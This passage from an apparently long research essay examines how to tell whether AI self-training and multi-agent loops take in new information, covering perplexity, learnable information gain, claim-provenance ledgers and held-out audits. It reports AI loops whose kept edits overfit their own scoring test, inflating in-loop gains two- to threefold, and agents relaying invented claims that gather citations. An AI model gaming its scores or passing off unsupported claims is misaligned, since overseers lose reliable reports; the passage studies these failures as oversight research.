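Much of the generated text contained repeated phrases, so Shumailov and colleagues also ran the loop with a penalty on repetition. Perplexity doubled compared with the original, and the drift toward probable text continued, so repetition is unlikely to explain the drift.

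A single average would hide the two opposite movements in those histograms. Suppose every passage starts with a perplexity of 20, and later 95% of passages have dropped to 10 while 5% have risen to 400. The mean perplexity has risen from 20 to 29.5, but the mean surprise (the logarithm of perplexity, averaged over passages) has fallen from 3.00 to 2.49 nats. The loop would therefore look less predictable by the first average and more predictable by the second, so it's safer to look at the whole histogram.

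### Reading a fall and a rise

Write $p_t$ for the distribution of the text in round $t$. Its average surprise under the reference model splits into two parts:

$$\text{average surprise} = H(p_t) + D(p_t\,\|\,q).$$

The first part is the variety of the text, and the second is its distance from the reference model's predictions. If the score falls, at least one of them has shrunk, and either way there is less room for new information.

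A drop in the score doesn't tell the observer what caused it. *FORTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) points out that beam search and similar methods favour probable sequences, so even a perfect model of human text would produce too much common text. Changing the sampling settings between rounds can therefore lower the score even when the loop's input stays the same.

A rise in the score is harder to interpret because both new facts and mistakes increase the distance from the reference model. Random strings increase both parts of the score at once. The closed test loop could raise its score by translating its 10 claims into Latin.

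The choice of reference model also matters. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues compared the probabilities that LLaMA-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, gave to text it had generated and to text it had not seen. After fine-tuning, the model gave clearly higher probabilities to its own text. The base version, before fine-tuning, showed no such gap. Someone who used the base version as the reference would have had no sign that the fine-tuned model was reading its own output.

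This doesn't contradict Shumailov and colleagues. They compared successive generations with each other, and their reference was the first fine-tuned model, which had written the first artificial dataset. But it suggests the reference should be the model that wrote the loop's first round, not an ancestor of it.

### Learnable information gain

A fixed reference model also becomes outdated. If a loop takes in a new subject in round 5 and only repeats it afterwards, the original model may still assign high surprise to text about that subject in round 50. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by fitting a new reference model in every round.

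They study loops in which a model trains on problems that it sets for itself. A "Questioner" writes maths problems and a "Solver" answers each one several times. In the usual version, the most common answer counts as correct. Both then train on the results, and the next round begins. To measure what a round adds, Wang and colleagues take these steps:

1. Fine-tune a small language model, with 160 million parameters, on the questions and answers of round $t-1$.
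2. Use it to compute the average surprise per token of round $t-1$.
3. Use the same small model to compute the average surprise per token of round $t$.
4. Subtract the first average from the second.

The result is the *learnable information gain*,

$$C_t = \bar\ell(D_t) - \bar\ell(D_{t-1}),$$

where $D_t$ is the text of round $t$ and $\bar\ell$ is the average surprise. If the small model predicts the new round as easily as the old one, the gain is zero.

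To see what the number consists of, let $p_{t-1}$ and $p_t$ be the distributions behind the two rounds and $P$ the distribution that the small model has learned. For any text $x$ from a distribution $p$,

$$-\ln P(x) = -\ln p(x) + \ln\frac{p(x)}{P(x)}.$$

Averaged over $p$, the first term on the right is the entropy of $p$ and the second is its divergence from $P$. Doing this for both rounds and subtracting gives

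$$C_t = \big[H(p_t) - H(p_{t-1})\big] + \big[D(p_t\|P) - D(p_{t-1}\|P)\big].$$

If the small model fits the last round exactly, then $P = p_{t-1}$ and the last divergence is zero. What remains is

$$C_t = D(p_t\,\|\,p_{t-1}) + H(p_t) - H(p_{t-1}),$$

with everything measured per token. The gain is how far the text has moved since the last round plus the change in its variety.

When the two rounds have the same distribution, the gain is zero even if the model fits badly, because the fitting error cancels in the subtraction. A model this small is therefore good enough to detect a standstill.

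The reverse doesn't hold, since the gain can be zero even when the output has changed a lot. Suppose the last round said "cat" and "dog" equally often, and the new round says only "cat". The loop has lost one of its two words, but the gain is zero because the divergence of 0.69 nats is cancelled by an equal drop in entropy. If instead "dog" made up 10% of the last round and all of the new one, the gain is 1.98 nats, although the loop already had the word.

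### What the gain predicted

Wang and colleagues ran a loop for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, using MATH, a set of competition maths problems. The gain reached zero at round 3 and stayed near zero after that. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at round 4.

Wang and colleagues sampled eight solutions for each of 500 problems, counted the different routes to the answer, and found that the solutions had become less varied. Four signals that researchers commonly watch fluctuated without clearly indicating this: the variance of the rewards, the entropy of the model's predictions, the share of distinct word sequences, and one minus self-BLEU.

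| Round | Accuracy (%) | Entropy of solution paths | Distinct correct paths per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.58 | 1.887 | 2.704 |
| 3 | 42.30 | 1.906 | 2.736 |
| 4 | 42.99 | 1.846 | 2.643 |
| 8 | 38.28 | 1.537 | 2.087 |
| 15 | 28.93 | 1.173 | 1.412 |

This supports counting kinds instead of phrases. Both path measures had already fallen by about 3% at round 4, when accuracy was still rising, though a drop that small could be chance.

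Some details of this run are inconsistent. Wang and colleagues introduce it as R-Zero, a published self-play method, but later call it "Vanilla" and list R-Zero separately, with R-Zero's best accuracy at round 9. They also date the decline to round 9 and conclude that the gain signaled it six rounds ahead. Their table shows accuracy well down by round 8, so the warning was shorter than that.

A bigger complication is that the run checked its answers against the true solutions, and Wang and colleagues count that check as a signal from outside the loop. Information could therefore still arrive after the gain reached zero, but the gain couldn't reflect it because the small model is given only the text.

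Across six methods, including this run, the gain fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. The drop also came one round before the peak with another model, Llama-3.1-8B, and on a programming task. Matching the lengths of the texts and standardising their format didn't change the round in which the alarm came, so superficial changes alone weren't triggering it.

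Using the gain to decide when to stop training requires no answer key, and it worked almost as well as watching accuracy on held-out problems. Stopping after two rounds in a row with low gain gave an average accuracy of 46.32%, compared with 47.01% for watching held-out accuracy and 39.01% for training through round 15. Picking the best checkpoint in hindsight gave 47.15%.

Accuracy kept rising after the alarm, since the alarm came before the peak. So a gain near zero shows that the text has stopped changing in ways the small model can detect, not that the loop has nothing left to learn from its own text. In these runs, the gain approached zero shortly before further training began to do harm.

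More importantly, all six runs were self-training loops of the same general kind. The experiments test whether the gain can predict a fall in accuracy, but not whether it differs between a loop that gets fresh facts and one that gets nothing from outside.

### Where the formula goes wrong

An open loop can have a gain of zero. Consider a loop that reads a dial every minute and records a digit, with all ten digits equally likely. Each digit provides 2.3 nats of new information, because it can't be predicted from the loop's history. But the distribution is the same in every round, so both the divergence and the change in entropy are zero. This measure therefore can't distinguish a loop that keeps taking in new readings from one that copies old ones.

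A real small model could behave differently if it memorised last round's readings, since it would then predict copies of them better than fresh readings. Wang and colleagues try to prevent this by fine-tuning for a single pass over the data, so that the model learns general patterns and not particular samples. This makes sense for maths problems, where another exercise of a familiar type adds little, but a new measurement in a familiar format may be what an observer is looking for.

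Noise causes the opposite mistake. When random strings first appear, the small model can't predict them and the gain jumps. If they keep coming at the same rate, the gain falls back to zero, because the last round also contained random strings.

The measure also looks back only one round, so a loop that alternated between two old subjects could score a positive gain every time it switched. *OCNR*, a method for stabilising self-play, trains a detector on a store of problems from past rounds and penalises the question-writer for proposing anything too similar. Such a detector would flag an old subject when it came back.

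Wang and colleagues accept that a positive gain shows only that a sample lies outside the last round. To choose outside material for training, they add a second score, which compares the sample's surprise under two small models, one trained on the Solver's correct answers and the other on its wrong ones. A useful sample looks more like the wrong answers. Adding outside problems chosen with both scores raised the average maths result from 53.55 to 55.67. The second score requires some way to mark the answers, which surprise alone can't provide.

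### Signs inside the model

An observer with access to the loop's current model can examine its predictions instead of scoring its text. *Predictive entropy* is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities over a fixed set of test passages. It is low when the model nearly always puts most of its probability on one token.

Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, retrained a model on its own output in five runs with TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories. Zhang counted a warning when predictive entropy had dropped to half its starting value or, if entropy was ambiguous, when a related measure of the model's internal movement gave the signal. Collapse counted as visible once perplexity on validation stories rose above five times its best value and stayed above that level. The warning came first in all five runs, at a median of generation 4, compared with generation 6 for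 visible collapse.

The size of that lead depends on where one draws the lines. Zhang repeated the experiment with GPT-2, an older model with 124 million parameters, on Wikipedia text:

| Generation | Entropy, own text only | Perplexity, own text only | Entropy, 10% real text | Perplexity, 10% real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 | 2.15 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
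| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

When the model trained only on its own text, entropy fell below half its starting value at generation 4, while perplexity didn't pass five times its minimum until generation 7. But perplexity had already started to rise at generation 3 and had more than doubled from its minimum by generation 4, so someone watching for any clear rise in perplexity would have lost little by ignoring entropy. The first two generations are better evidence for tracking entropy, because it fell while perplexity was still improving. Even that fall is hard to interpret in isolation, because a model that learns a subject well also becomes more certain.

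Predictive entropy does badly on the loop with 10% real text, which is the better test. For the first three generations, this loop had lower entropy than the other, even though it was getting human text. It recovered later, while the other loop collapsed. An observer judging by entropy after generation 3 would have picked the wrong loop as the one recycling its own output. Wang and colleagues also found predictive entropy uninformative in their maths run, so its value as an early sign seems to vary with the kind of loop.

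Gambetta and colleagues measure much the same narrowing with the *Gini coefficient*, a measure economists use for income inequality. They apply it to how unevenly a model spreads probability over its 100 most likely next tokens. With only four tokens, the coefficient would be 0 if each had a probability of 25%, and 0.72 if one had 97% and the other three had 1% each. They also calculate the share of prompts for which a single token has a probability above 99%.

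They retrained Llama2-7B for ten steps, each time on 1,000 documents that were half fixed human prompt and half model continuation. Both measures rose. For a research abstract that broke off at "In this…", the first model ranked "paper" only a little above the alternatives, but by step 10 the model ranked it far above them. When they combined data from all three of their sources, the model's accuracy at choosing sensible endings for everyday sentences fell by about 23% of its starting value.

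In their next experiment, they sorted 10,000 human documents and 10,000 generated ones by perplexity, split each set into ten groups, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on each group. Generated text produced more concentration than human text, but within both sets the most predictable documents produced the most. Rising concentration is therefore evidence that a model is training on text it could already predict, but it doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote that text.

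In practice, perplexity still separated human text from generated text quite well. When Gambetta and colleagues trained the model only on the 1,000 documents with the highest perplexity, generated text never made up more than 3% of the selection, though it was around 40% of the pool by the last step. Fewer than 100 of the 1,000 documents were Wikipedia articles each time. This selection also kept concentration lower than training on randomly chosen human documents did. Gambetta and colleagues acknowledge that random text could get through such a filter and suggest an upper limit on perplexity to keep it out.

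Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues also use a model's overconfidence about its own text to delay collapse. During training, their method skips every token to which the model already gives more than a set probability, such as 90%. Models trained this way tolerated more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they collapsed. That supports the link between predictable text and collapse, but skipping tokens doesn't show where the remaining ones came from.

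### Surprise in the five test loops

If all items in the five test loops are equally long, and the starting model assigns a surprise of 2 nats per token to recycled claims, 4 to new facts and new theorems, and 9 to random words, the loop fed with new facts averages $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 4 = 2.4$ nats per token. The noisy loop averages $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 9 = 3.4$.

The table also gives the learnable information gain, first for the round when the extra 20 items appear and then for later rounds with the same mix. The assumption is that the small model gives the same surprises as the starting model in the first round and fits the mix exactly afterwards.

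| Loop | Average surprise (nats) | Perplexity | Gain when the extra items appear | Gain in later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 2.0 | 7.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Fed with repeats | 2.0 | 7.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Fed with new facts | 2.4 | 11.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Closed with a checker | 2.4 | 11.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Noisy | 3.4 | 30.0 | 1.4 | 0 |

The noisy loop's output looks newest on both measures. An upper limit of, say, 6 nats per item would remove its random words but not an invented instrument reading, which could easily score the same 4 nats as a real one. After the first round, the gain is zero for every loop, including the one that still takes in 20 fresh readings a round.

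The reference model correctly scores the loop fed with repeats like the closed loop, since it contains nothing new to the starting model. The closed loop with a checker is a harder case for the argument. Nothing comes in from outside, yet its output is less predictable to the starting model than the plain closed loop's, because a theorem can follow from familiar axioms and still be something the model would hardly ever write.

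## The case for tracing claims to their sources

Sometimes no measure based on the text alone can distinguish an invented rainfall figure from one that somebody read off a rain gauge. A finished text is poor evidence of where its claims came from, so while the loop runs, the observer should record each claim's source and the steps it passed through. Researchers call this record the claim's *provenance*.

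If a complete log shows that no document, message, measurement or random draw entered the loop during a run, the loop was closed during that run, however varied or surprising its output. It is much harder to show that an input was new and reached the output.

### A claim ledger

An observer can organise the record as a ledger, with one line per claim:

1. Split each round's output into separate claims, as Wright and colleagues did to measure diversity.
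2. Link each claim to the messages, documents and tool results that support it. A tool result is whatever a program, such as a search engine or a calculator, returns to the agent.
3. If the loop itself produced one of those items, look up what supported that item, and continue until there is nothing further back. The last item is a root.
4. Mark each root as inside or outside the loop's boundary, and merge outside roots with a common origin, such as two news sites that print the same agency report.
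5. Count the independent outside roots, and ignore the number of citations.

If $R_t$ is the set of outside roots behind round $t$, the number of new ones is

$$N_t = \left|\,R_t \setminus (R_1 \cup \dots \cup R_{t-1})\,\right|.$$

A loop that rereads the same file every round adds no new sources after the first round, even if it cites the file a thousand times.

Suppose five agents, A to E, are discussing last night's weather in Lisbon. Agent A writes that 12 mm of rain fell. This is a guess, because A hasn't looked anything up.

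| Message | What it cites for "12 mm" | Outside roots |
|---|---|---|
| A, round 1 | Nothing | 0 |
| B, round 1 | A | 0 |
| C, round 1 | A and B | 0 |
| D, round 1 | B and C | 0 |
| E, round 1 | C and D | 0 |
| A, round 2 | E | 0 |

By round 2, all five agents, including A, have a citation for the figure, and there are eight citations in total. The ledger needs a separate line for each message, because with one line per agent, the trail would lead from A to E and back to A without ever reaching the guess.

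The data processing inequality explains why the citations are worthless here. If $X$ is the actual rainfall and $G$ is A's guess, then everything the agents wrote about the figure depends on $X$ only through $G$, so

$$I(X;\,A,B,C,D,E) \le I(X;G).$$

Agent A had no information about last night's weather, so the right side is zero.

The difference between roots and citations also matters when the original source is decent. Suppose a source confirms a true figure 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, and the odds that the figure is true start at 1 to 1. Five independent confirmations raise the odds to $4^5$, or 1,024 to 1. Five agents repeating a single source's confirmation raise them only to 4 to 1. If A had read a rain gauge, the table would still contain eight citations but only one root, or two if D had read a second gauge.

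### What counts as a link

The ledger is only as reliable as its links between claims and sources, and a citation alone doesn't show that a source supports a claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what AI agents do, treats citation, relevance, support, contradiction and omission as separate conditions. Suppose Agent A claims that 12 mm of rain fell in Lisbon last night and attaches a weather page. This establishes only that a citation is present. The page could be relevant, because it covers Lisbon, and still lack last night's rainfall. It supports the claim if it gives 12 mm and contradicts it if it gives 3 mm. If A had also fetched a correction and left it out, that would be an omission, and nobody could discover it by checking the cited page.

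The survey also separates support from influence. A false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting anything, and a document can support a claim that the agent would have made anyway. To cover both, Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe a run as a graph with nine types of link. A link can record that a step read or produced something, that one text derives from another, that a text supports a claim, or that a step would have gone differently without some input. Reading a page before writing a sentence doesn't by itself create a link between the two.

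Links also differ in how they are recorded. The software that runs an agent can log directly which documents a step read. A person or a model has to judge whether a document supports a claim, and finding out whether the claim depended on that document usually takes a rerun with the document changed or removed. The weakest links are those the agent declares itself, including its citations and its account of its reasoning. More detailed logging can't test these links. For an agent that somebody will later audit, Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping ordinary step-by-step logs and spending the rest of the budget on reruns and careful annotation.

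For a loop, this suggests keeping two root counts. The first covers the roots behind everything an agent had in front of it when it wrote a claim. This is an upper limit, since any of that material could be a source. The second covers only the roots behind the passages that support the claim, and is smaller and usually more realistic. A big gap between the two means that the agent uses little of what it reads, or that the observer's checks are missing some of the supporting passages.

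The tools for tracing claims to their sources are immature. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests a complete chain from source to final claim. The tracing systems they reviewed have no reported protection against later changes to the log, which would be a serious weakness in a loop whose agents can edit their own files.

*Grading the Narrators* (2026) points out that multi-agent systems have one advantage, which is that developers know in advance where claims will be passed on and can record what happens there. The paper also notes that existing methods for estimating trust tend to rely on an agent's past record or on agreement between agents, without tracing the chain behind each claim. A method based on agreement would have given A's guess the highest trust score.

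### Passing the record along with the claim

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested what happens when agents have to pass the record along themselves. The claims came from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted them. Each claim went through five agents in a row. Each agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next one, but none received anything to verify the claim with.

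In the text-only version, each agent received only the previous agent's summary. In the other version, it received a structured record with the claim, its support status, source, evidence and history, and had to return the same fields. Cao and Dou tested both versions in chains that used a single model at every stage, for each of five small open models, and in a chain that used all five in a fixed order. They repeated every run with three random seeds. A program that checks whether one sentence implies another then compared each output with the original claim.

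| After five agents | Same model, text only | Same model, with record | Mixed models, text only | Mixed models, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still equivalent to the original claim | 62.67% | 96.95% | 31.33% | 95.73% |
| Adds to the original claim | 14.67% | 0.49% | 28.93% | 0.67% |
| Contradicts the original claim | 11.37% | 1.57% | 20.67% | 2.07% |
| Average share of unsupported details | 31.1% | 2.1% | 59.0% | 2.9% |

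The text-only columns are a good argument for tracing. No evidence entered these pipelines, yet by the end of the mixed sequence an average of 59% of the factual details in an output had no support in the original claim. Someone who counted claims or measured surprise would see a lot of new material, while a complete ledger of sources would show that none of it came from outside the pipeline.

The reason the record helped so much is less clear. An agent that receives a claim in a labelled field can copy it into the same field of its answer, while an agent that receives plain text and a request for a summary will probably reword it. In the mixed sequence with the record, the first three agents' outputs were all equivalent to the original and the measured drift in meaning was zero, which looks like copying. Cao and Dou leave it to future work to test which parts of the record matter.

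The record was preserved less reliably than the claims. An output passed only if the agent returned valid fields with the status, source, evidence and history intact. In the mixed sequence, 64.60% of outputs passed at the fourth agent and 99.93% at the fifth. The rise is misleading because the check compares each agent's output only with the record that agent received, which may already have been damaged. At most 64.6% of the chains can have passed at every stage. In the same-model runs, the maximum was 84.3%, and if failures at different stages were independent, only about 60% of chains would have passed throughout. It seems safer to have the surrounding software keep the record than to ask the agents to copy it.

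The framework doesn't check whether claims are true. The experiment used five agents in a line, with no branches and no feedback, whereas a loop would send the fifth agent's output back to the first.

### When a loop's own answers come back as sources

A ledger that stops at the web page can be badly wrong if the loop wrote the page. Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this case in *RAG Collapse*. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers a question after reading documents that a search finds. Druck and Smith work at Graphite Growth, a company with its own tool for tracking AI prompts.

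One experiment started with real pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for 1,019 questions, such as which Twitch streamers are the best. In each round, a model answered the question ten times using its references. The model was then called again to expand an answer into an online article without changing its content, and later rounds could use the article as a reference. In one design, these articles replaced all the references after the first round. In another, they replaced one reference per round. In the third and most realistic, they joined a growing pool that the model searched, so the original pages stayed available.

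Druck and Smith counted a question about products, people or places as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same ones. They counted any other question as collapsed when a model judge rated every pair of answers it checked as paraphrases. By these definitions, 79.6% of the 1,528 simulations ended in collapse. Control runs without self-written articles showed only the usual variation between answers.

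Replacing a single article per round was often enough to cause collapse. With that design, 22.8% of the questions about named things had collapsed by the second round, compared with about 3% at the start. When every reference was replaced at once, the figure was 28.7%. In the Twitch example, each streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none by round five, and one had gone from half of the answers to all of them. Which streamers survived differed between repeated runs, much as chance determines which outcome survives in a retraining loop.

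The model also cited its own articles far more often than the original pages. In the second round, it cited its own articles 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for original pages that an AI-text detector classified as AI-generated and 7.4% for those classified as human-written. This was partly because its articles answered the question more directly. But even among references with top scores for directness, relevance and organisation, it cited its own articles 38.2% of the time and the original pages 13.3% of the time.

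After full replacement, the model still worked from a set of numbered references, as it had in the first round. Counting each reference as an outside source would give a full set of outside sources every round, even though tracing the articles back would turn up no outside source newer than the original pages.

Agreement between different models can be just as empty. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Web Dynamics*, gave three models, from American, Chinese and French companies, a shared pool of 20 posts about cryptocurrencies. At each step, every model read a random half of the pool, wrote one-sentence answers about the future of Bitcoin, and posted one of them back. After $t$ steps, the share of machine-written posts was

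$$\frac{3t}{20+3t},$$

which passes one half at step 7 and reaches 90% at step 60. Over those 60 steps, a combined measure of the distance between the three models' average answers fell from over 20 to about 5. At the end, all three predicted mainstream adoption driven by institutions, more users and regulation, in nearly the same words. A reader might take this for three independent forecasts, but nothing new had entered the pool since the first 20 posts.

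Both experiments are simulations, and Druck and Smith don't claim to have shown that the same collapse is happening on the real web. They do show that the conditions for it exist. The same detector classified 42.7% of the pages ChatGPT cited for their questions in June 2026 as AI-generated, up from 38.9% in January. But they couldn't tell which of those pages came from ChatGPT's own answers, because nobody had recorded where the pages' content came from.

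### When nobody kept a record

Without a record of where a text came from, an observer can try to infer its origin from the text itself. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) trained detectors on human text from ten subject areas and on the output of 27 language models. The detector they chose was right 94.8% of the time on new text from those areas and models, and 86.1% of the time on four new areas and a model absent from its training data, GPT-4.

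When machine text is uncommon, a detector with 86.1% accuracy can be wrong about most of the documents it flags. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 documents are machine-written and the detector has the same error rate for both kinds. It would flag 86 of the machine-written documents and 125 of the 900 human-written ones, so about 59% of the flagged documents would be human-written.

For retraining, this sort of error can be tolerable. Drayson and colleagues retrained two small models for nine generations on pools of human and machine text without telling the method which was which. Instead of deleting suspect documents, they sampled documents with weights

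$$w_i \propto (1-q_i)^b,$$

where $q_i$ is the detector's estimate that document $i$ is machine-written and $b$ is a correction for the detector's bias toward that answer. This prevented collapse in every mixture they tried, and with equal amounts of human and machine text it worked better than training on the human text alone. The largest model had only 360 million parameters. A training mixture needs to be right only on average, though, while a ledger needs the right origin for each claim.

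Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, avoid judging single documents and score a whole collection. They measure its variety of words, how quickly rare phrases thin out, and how much three small language models disagree about its predictability. If $f$ holds these three numbers, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are their mean and covariance in text known to be human, the score is

$$s = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)}.$$

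This is the distance from normal human text, adjusted for how much human text itself varies.

The share of clean text flagged by mistake depended on how Myakala and colleagues set the cutoff. They aimed for 5%, but a simple cutoff flagged 21.1% of the clean legal, clinical and encyclopedic samples, which are repetitive by nature. When they set the cutoff by resampling a separate set of clean text, the rate was between 4.4% and 6.7% in all six subject areas. In another test, the chance that a machine-written document scored above a human one ranged from 0.81 to 0.97, depending on the generator, but each comparison used only 12 documents of each kind. All the machine text came from templates or a single pass of a model, so, as Myakala and colleagues acknowledge, the results can't show whether the score would distinguish a loop's recycled output from other machine text.

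Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would not show whether the text contains new information. For example, a program that writes up rain-gauge readings produces machine text full of new facts, and a journalist who asks a chatbot for the best films ever made and writes up the list by hand produces human text that contains the model's answer. Druck and Smith raise a case like the journalist's as one that detection would miss.

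### Where the trail breaks

A model's weights have no source labels. As Druck and Smith note, a model that answers without searching can't attribute its answer to a particular training document. The ledger has no link for such a claim, which could be a memory, a deduction or a guess. All three come from inside the boundary, so the missing source is less of a problem for judging inflow than for tracing claims after the loop retrains its model. Each round of training blends thousands of documents into one set of weights, so the observer can list the files that went in but can't trace a later sentence to any of them.

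Rewording can also break links when an incomplete log forces an observer to match claims by meaning. Cao and Dou's text-only results give a rough idea of how often. After five different models, only 31% of outputs still matched the original claim. Accepting outputs that implied the original but added to it would raise that to 60%, but would also attribute the additions to a source that doesn't contain them.

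A model can also cite a document it didn't use. Suppose an agent already has Portugal's capital in its weights but fetches an encyclopedia page and cites it. The page exists, came from outside and fully supports the claim, so the citation passes every check on the ledger. The information flow is still zero by the definition of informational closure, because the agent's own state already determined what it would write. To detect this, somebody has to change the input, for instance by planting a fact the model couldn't know, and see whether the output changes.

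### Tracing in the five test loops

Suppose the log is complete and each item that arrives in the five test loops counts as an independent source.

| Loop | New outside roots per round | What the roots are |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0 | None |
| Fed with repeats | 20 | Documents that restate the 10 claims |
| Noisy | 20 | Random draws |
| Fed with new facts | 20 | Instrument readings |
| Closed with a checker | 0 | None |

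Tracing separates two pairs of loops that the text-based measures couldn't tell apart. The closed loop and the loop fed with repeats write the same text, but only the loop fed with repeats has outside sources. And if the noisy loop turned its random draws into plausible rainfall figures, the ledger would show that they came from a random-number generator instead of a rain gauge. Tracing wouldn't reveal a broken gauge, because it shows only that a figure came from an instrument, not that the instrument works.

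The obvious failure is the count of 20 for the loop fed with repeats. Merging roots helps if the documents copied one another, but 20 people could have written down the same 10 claims independently. Their agreement might make a doubtful claim more credible, but if the claims were already certain, the documents add nothing new. The observer can only discover this by comparing their content with earlier lines of the ledger, which brings back the clustering errors that inflate claim counts.

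For the closed loop with a checker, zero is the correct inflow, because each theorem traces back to the axioms and to steps the checker accepted, all inside the boundary. Even if nobody had derived those 20 theorems before, the root count is the same as for a loop that has only reworded its 10 claims.

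## The case for testing results on data the loop never sees

A record of sources can show that a document reached a loop, but it takes a test to show that the loop learned from it. If a loop has learned something about the world, it should do better on questions that it could neither see beforehand nor influence. For example, if its answers about last night's rain in Lisbon keep getting more accurate, it is taking in new information.

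Loops that edit code keep only the edits that raise a score, but this constant scoring doesn't replace a test on outside data. Because the score decides which edits survive, a high score after a few hundred rounds may mean only that the edits suit that particular test. He et al. measured how much of the gain inside such loops also appears on outside data.

### Three scores for one loop

In these loops, a model proposes each code patch with a one-sentence description, and the loop keeps the patch only if it raises the score by more than a noise threshold. He and colleagues tracked the variety of the edits for 500 iterations and took most other measurements at iteration 300, usually averaging three runs.

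Each loop has three scores. The *in-loop score* determines which edits are kept. The *audit score* is computed on other datasets every ten iterations, and the model that proposes the edits never receives it. The *blind score* is computed on a third group of datasets. A separate script computes it once, after the run ends, and no part of the loop reads it.

| What the loop edits | In-loop score | Audit score | Blind score |
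|---|---|---|---|
| Training code for a small language model | Surprise per token on text like the training data | Perplexity on LAMBADA (stories) and C4 (web text) | Surprise per token on WikiText-103 (Wikipedia) |
| Code that tunes a model to follow instructions | Win rate on 500 Alpaca instructions | MMLU (exam questions) and IFEval (precise instructions) | Win rate on 500 Dolly instructions |
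| Code that tunes a model on maths word problems | Accuracy on GSM8K (word problems) | ARC-Easy (school science) and MATH-500 (competition maths) | SVAMP (word problems) |
| A program that prompts a fixed model with questions | Accuracy on ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge (harder science) and CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA (science) |

The win rate is the share of answers that a judge prefers to a fixed reference answer. The *faithfulness gap* is the in-loop gain minus the audited gain, both measured from the starting code:

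$$\Delta_t = g_t^{\text{loop}} - g_t^{\text{audit}}.$$

In the first task, the loop cut surprise on its own test by 0.142 nats per token. On the audit data, perplexity fell from 45.6 to 43.0 for LAMBADA and from 28.8 to 27.2 for C4. The logarithms of those two ratios are 0.059 and 0.057, an average gain of 0.058 nats. The gap is therefore 0.084 nats, and the ratio of the two gains is

$$\frac{0.058}{0.142} = 0.41.$$

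On the blind data, the ratio was 0.39. Across the four tasks, the audited ratio ranged from 0.38 to 0.49, so by iteration 300 the in-loop gains overstated the audited gains by a factor of 2.0 to 2.6.

### Different lines, the same idea

He and colleagues tracked the variety of the edits in four ways. The first is edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one patch into another, adjusted for length. On the instruction-tuning task it stayed between 0.66 and 0.68 throughout, so anyone who looked only at this measure would have seen no cause for concern.

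For the second measure, they embedded the one-sentence descriptions, grouped them by meaning and counted the groups still gaining members. This is the count that fell by 50 to 70%. The third is the entropy of the edits across nine kinds, such as changes to the architecture, the data or the learning rate (the size of each training step). On the instruction-tuning task, it fell from 1.76 nats at iteration 30 to 1.18 at iteration 300, which is equivalent to going from 5.8 equally common kinds of edit to 3.3. The fourth, similarity to published research abstracts, rose from 0.60 to 0.72.

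By iteration 200 of the pretraining runs, 74% of accepted edits adjusted the learning-rate schedule or the settings of the optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights). One run lengthened the schedule's warm-up from 200 to 240 steps, then shortened it to 220 about 30 iterations later.

The choice of measuring tools doesn't seem to explain the narrowing. Three people labelled 300 of the edits by hand, and the entropy of their labels fell from 1.72 to 1.21. A program that looked only at the code, without using a language model, classified 71% of the late edits as learning-rate or optimizer edits.

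### Overfitting, or just a different test?

The ratio could be below 1 simply because the audit tests measure other skills. Somebody who gets better at maths word problems won't necessarily improve as much at school science.

To check this, He and colleagues applied 12 improvements from published training recipes, one at a time, and found an average ratio of 0.93. Eight edits they had designed to suit only the in-loop test averaged 0.11. This is good evidence that the ratio can separate real improvements from fake ones, although they tested the published improvements on only two of the four tasks.

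The random-search control is more revealing. It drew edits at random from 200 that the model had suggested at the start, so it couldn't adapt to the feedback, and its ratios were between 0.74 and 0.81. Multiplying each in-loop gain by its ratio gives the audited gain:

| Task | In-loop gain, adaptive | In-loop gain, random | Audited gain, adaptive | Audited gain, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (nats) | 0.142 | 0.073 | 0.058 | 0.057 |
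| Instructions (points) | 8.9 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Maths (points) | 11.7 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Prompting (points) | 9.4 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Adapting to the feedback roughly doubled the gain on the in-loop score and added very little anywhere else.

He and colleagues also argue that a mismatch between tests would produce a constant gap, whereas theirs kept widening. This argument is weaker, because even if a constant 40% of every gain carried over, the gap would widen as the gains grew. A fall in the fraction carried over would be better evidence. When they extended the instruction-tuning task to 1,000 iterations, that fraction did fall, from 0.46 to 0.31, though in a single run.

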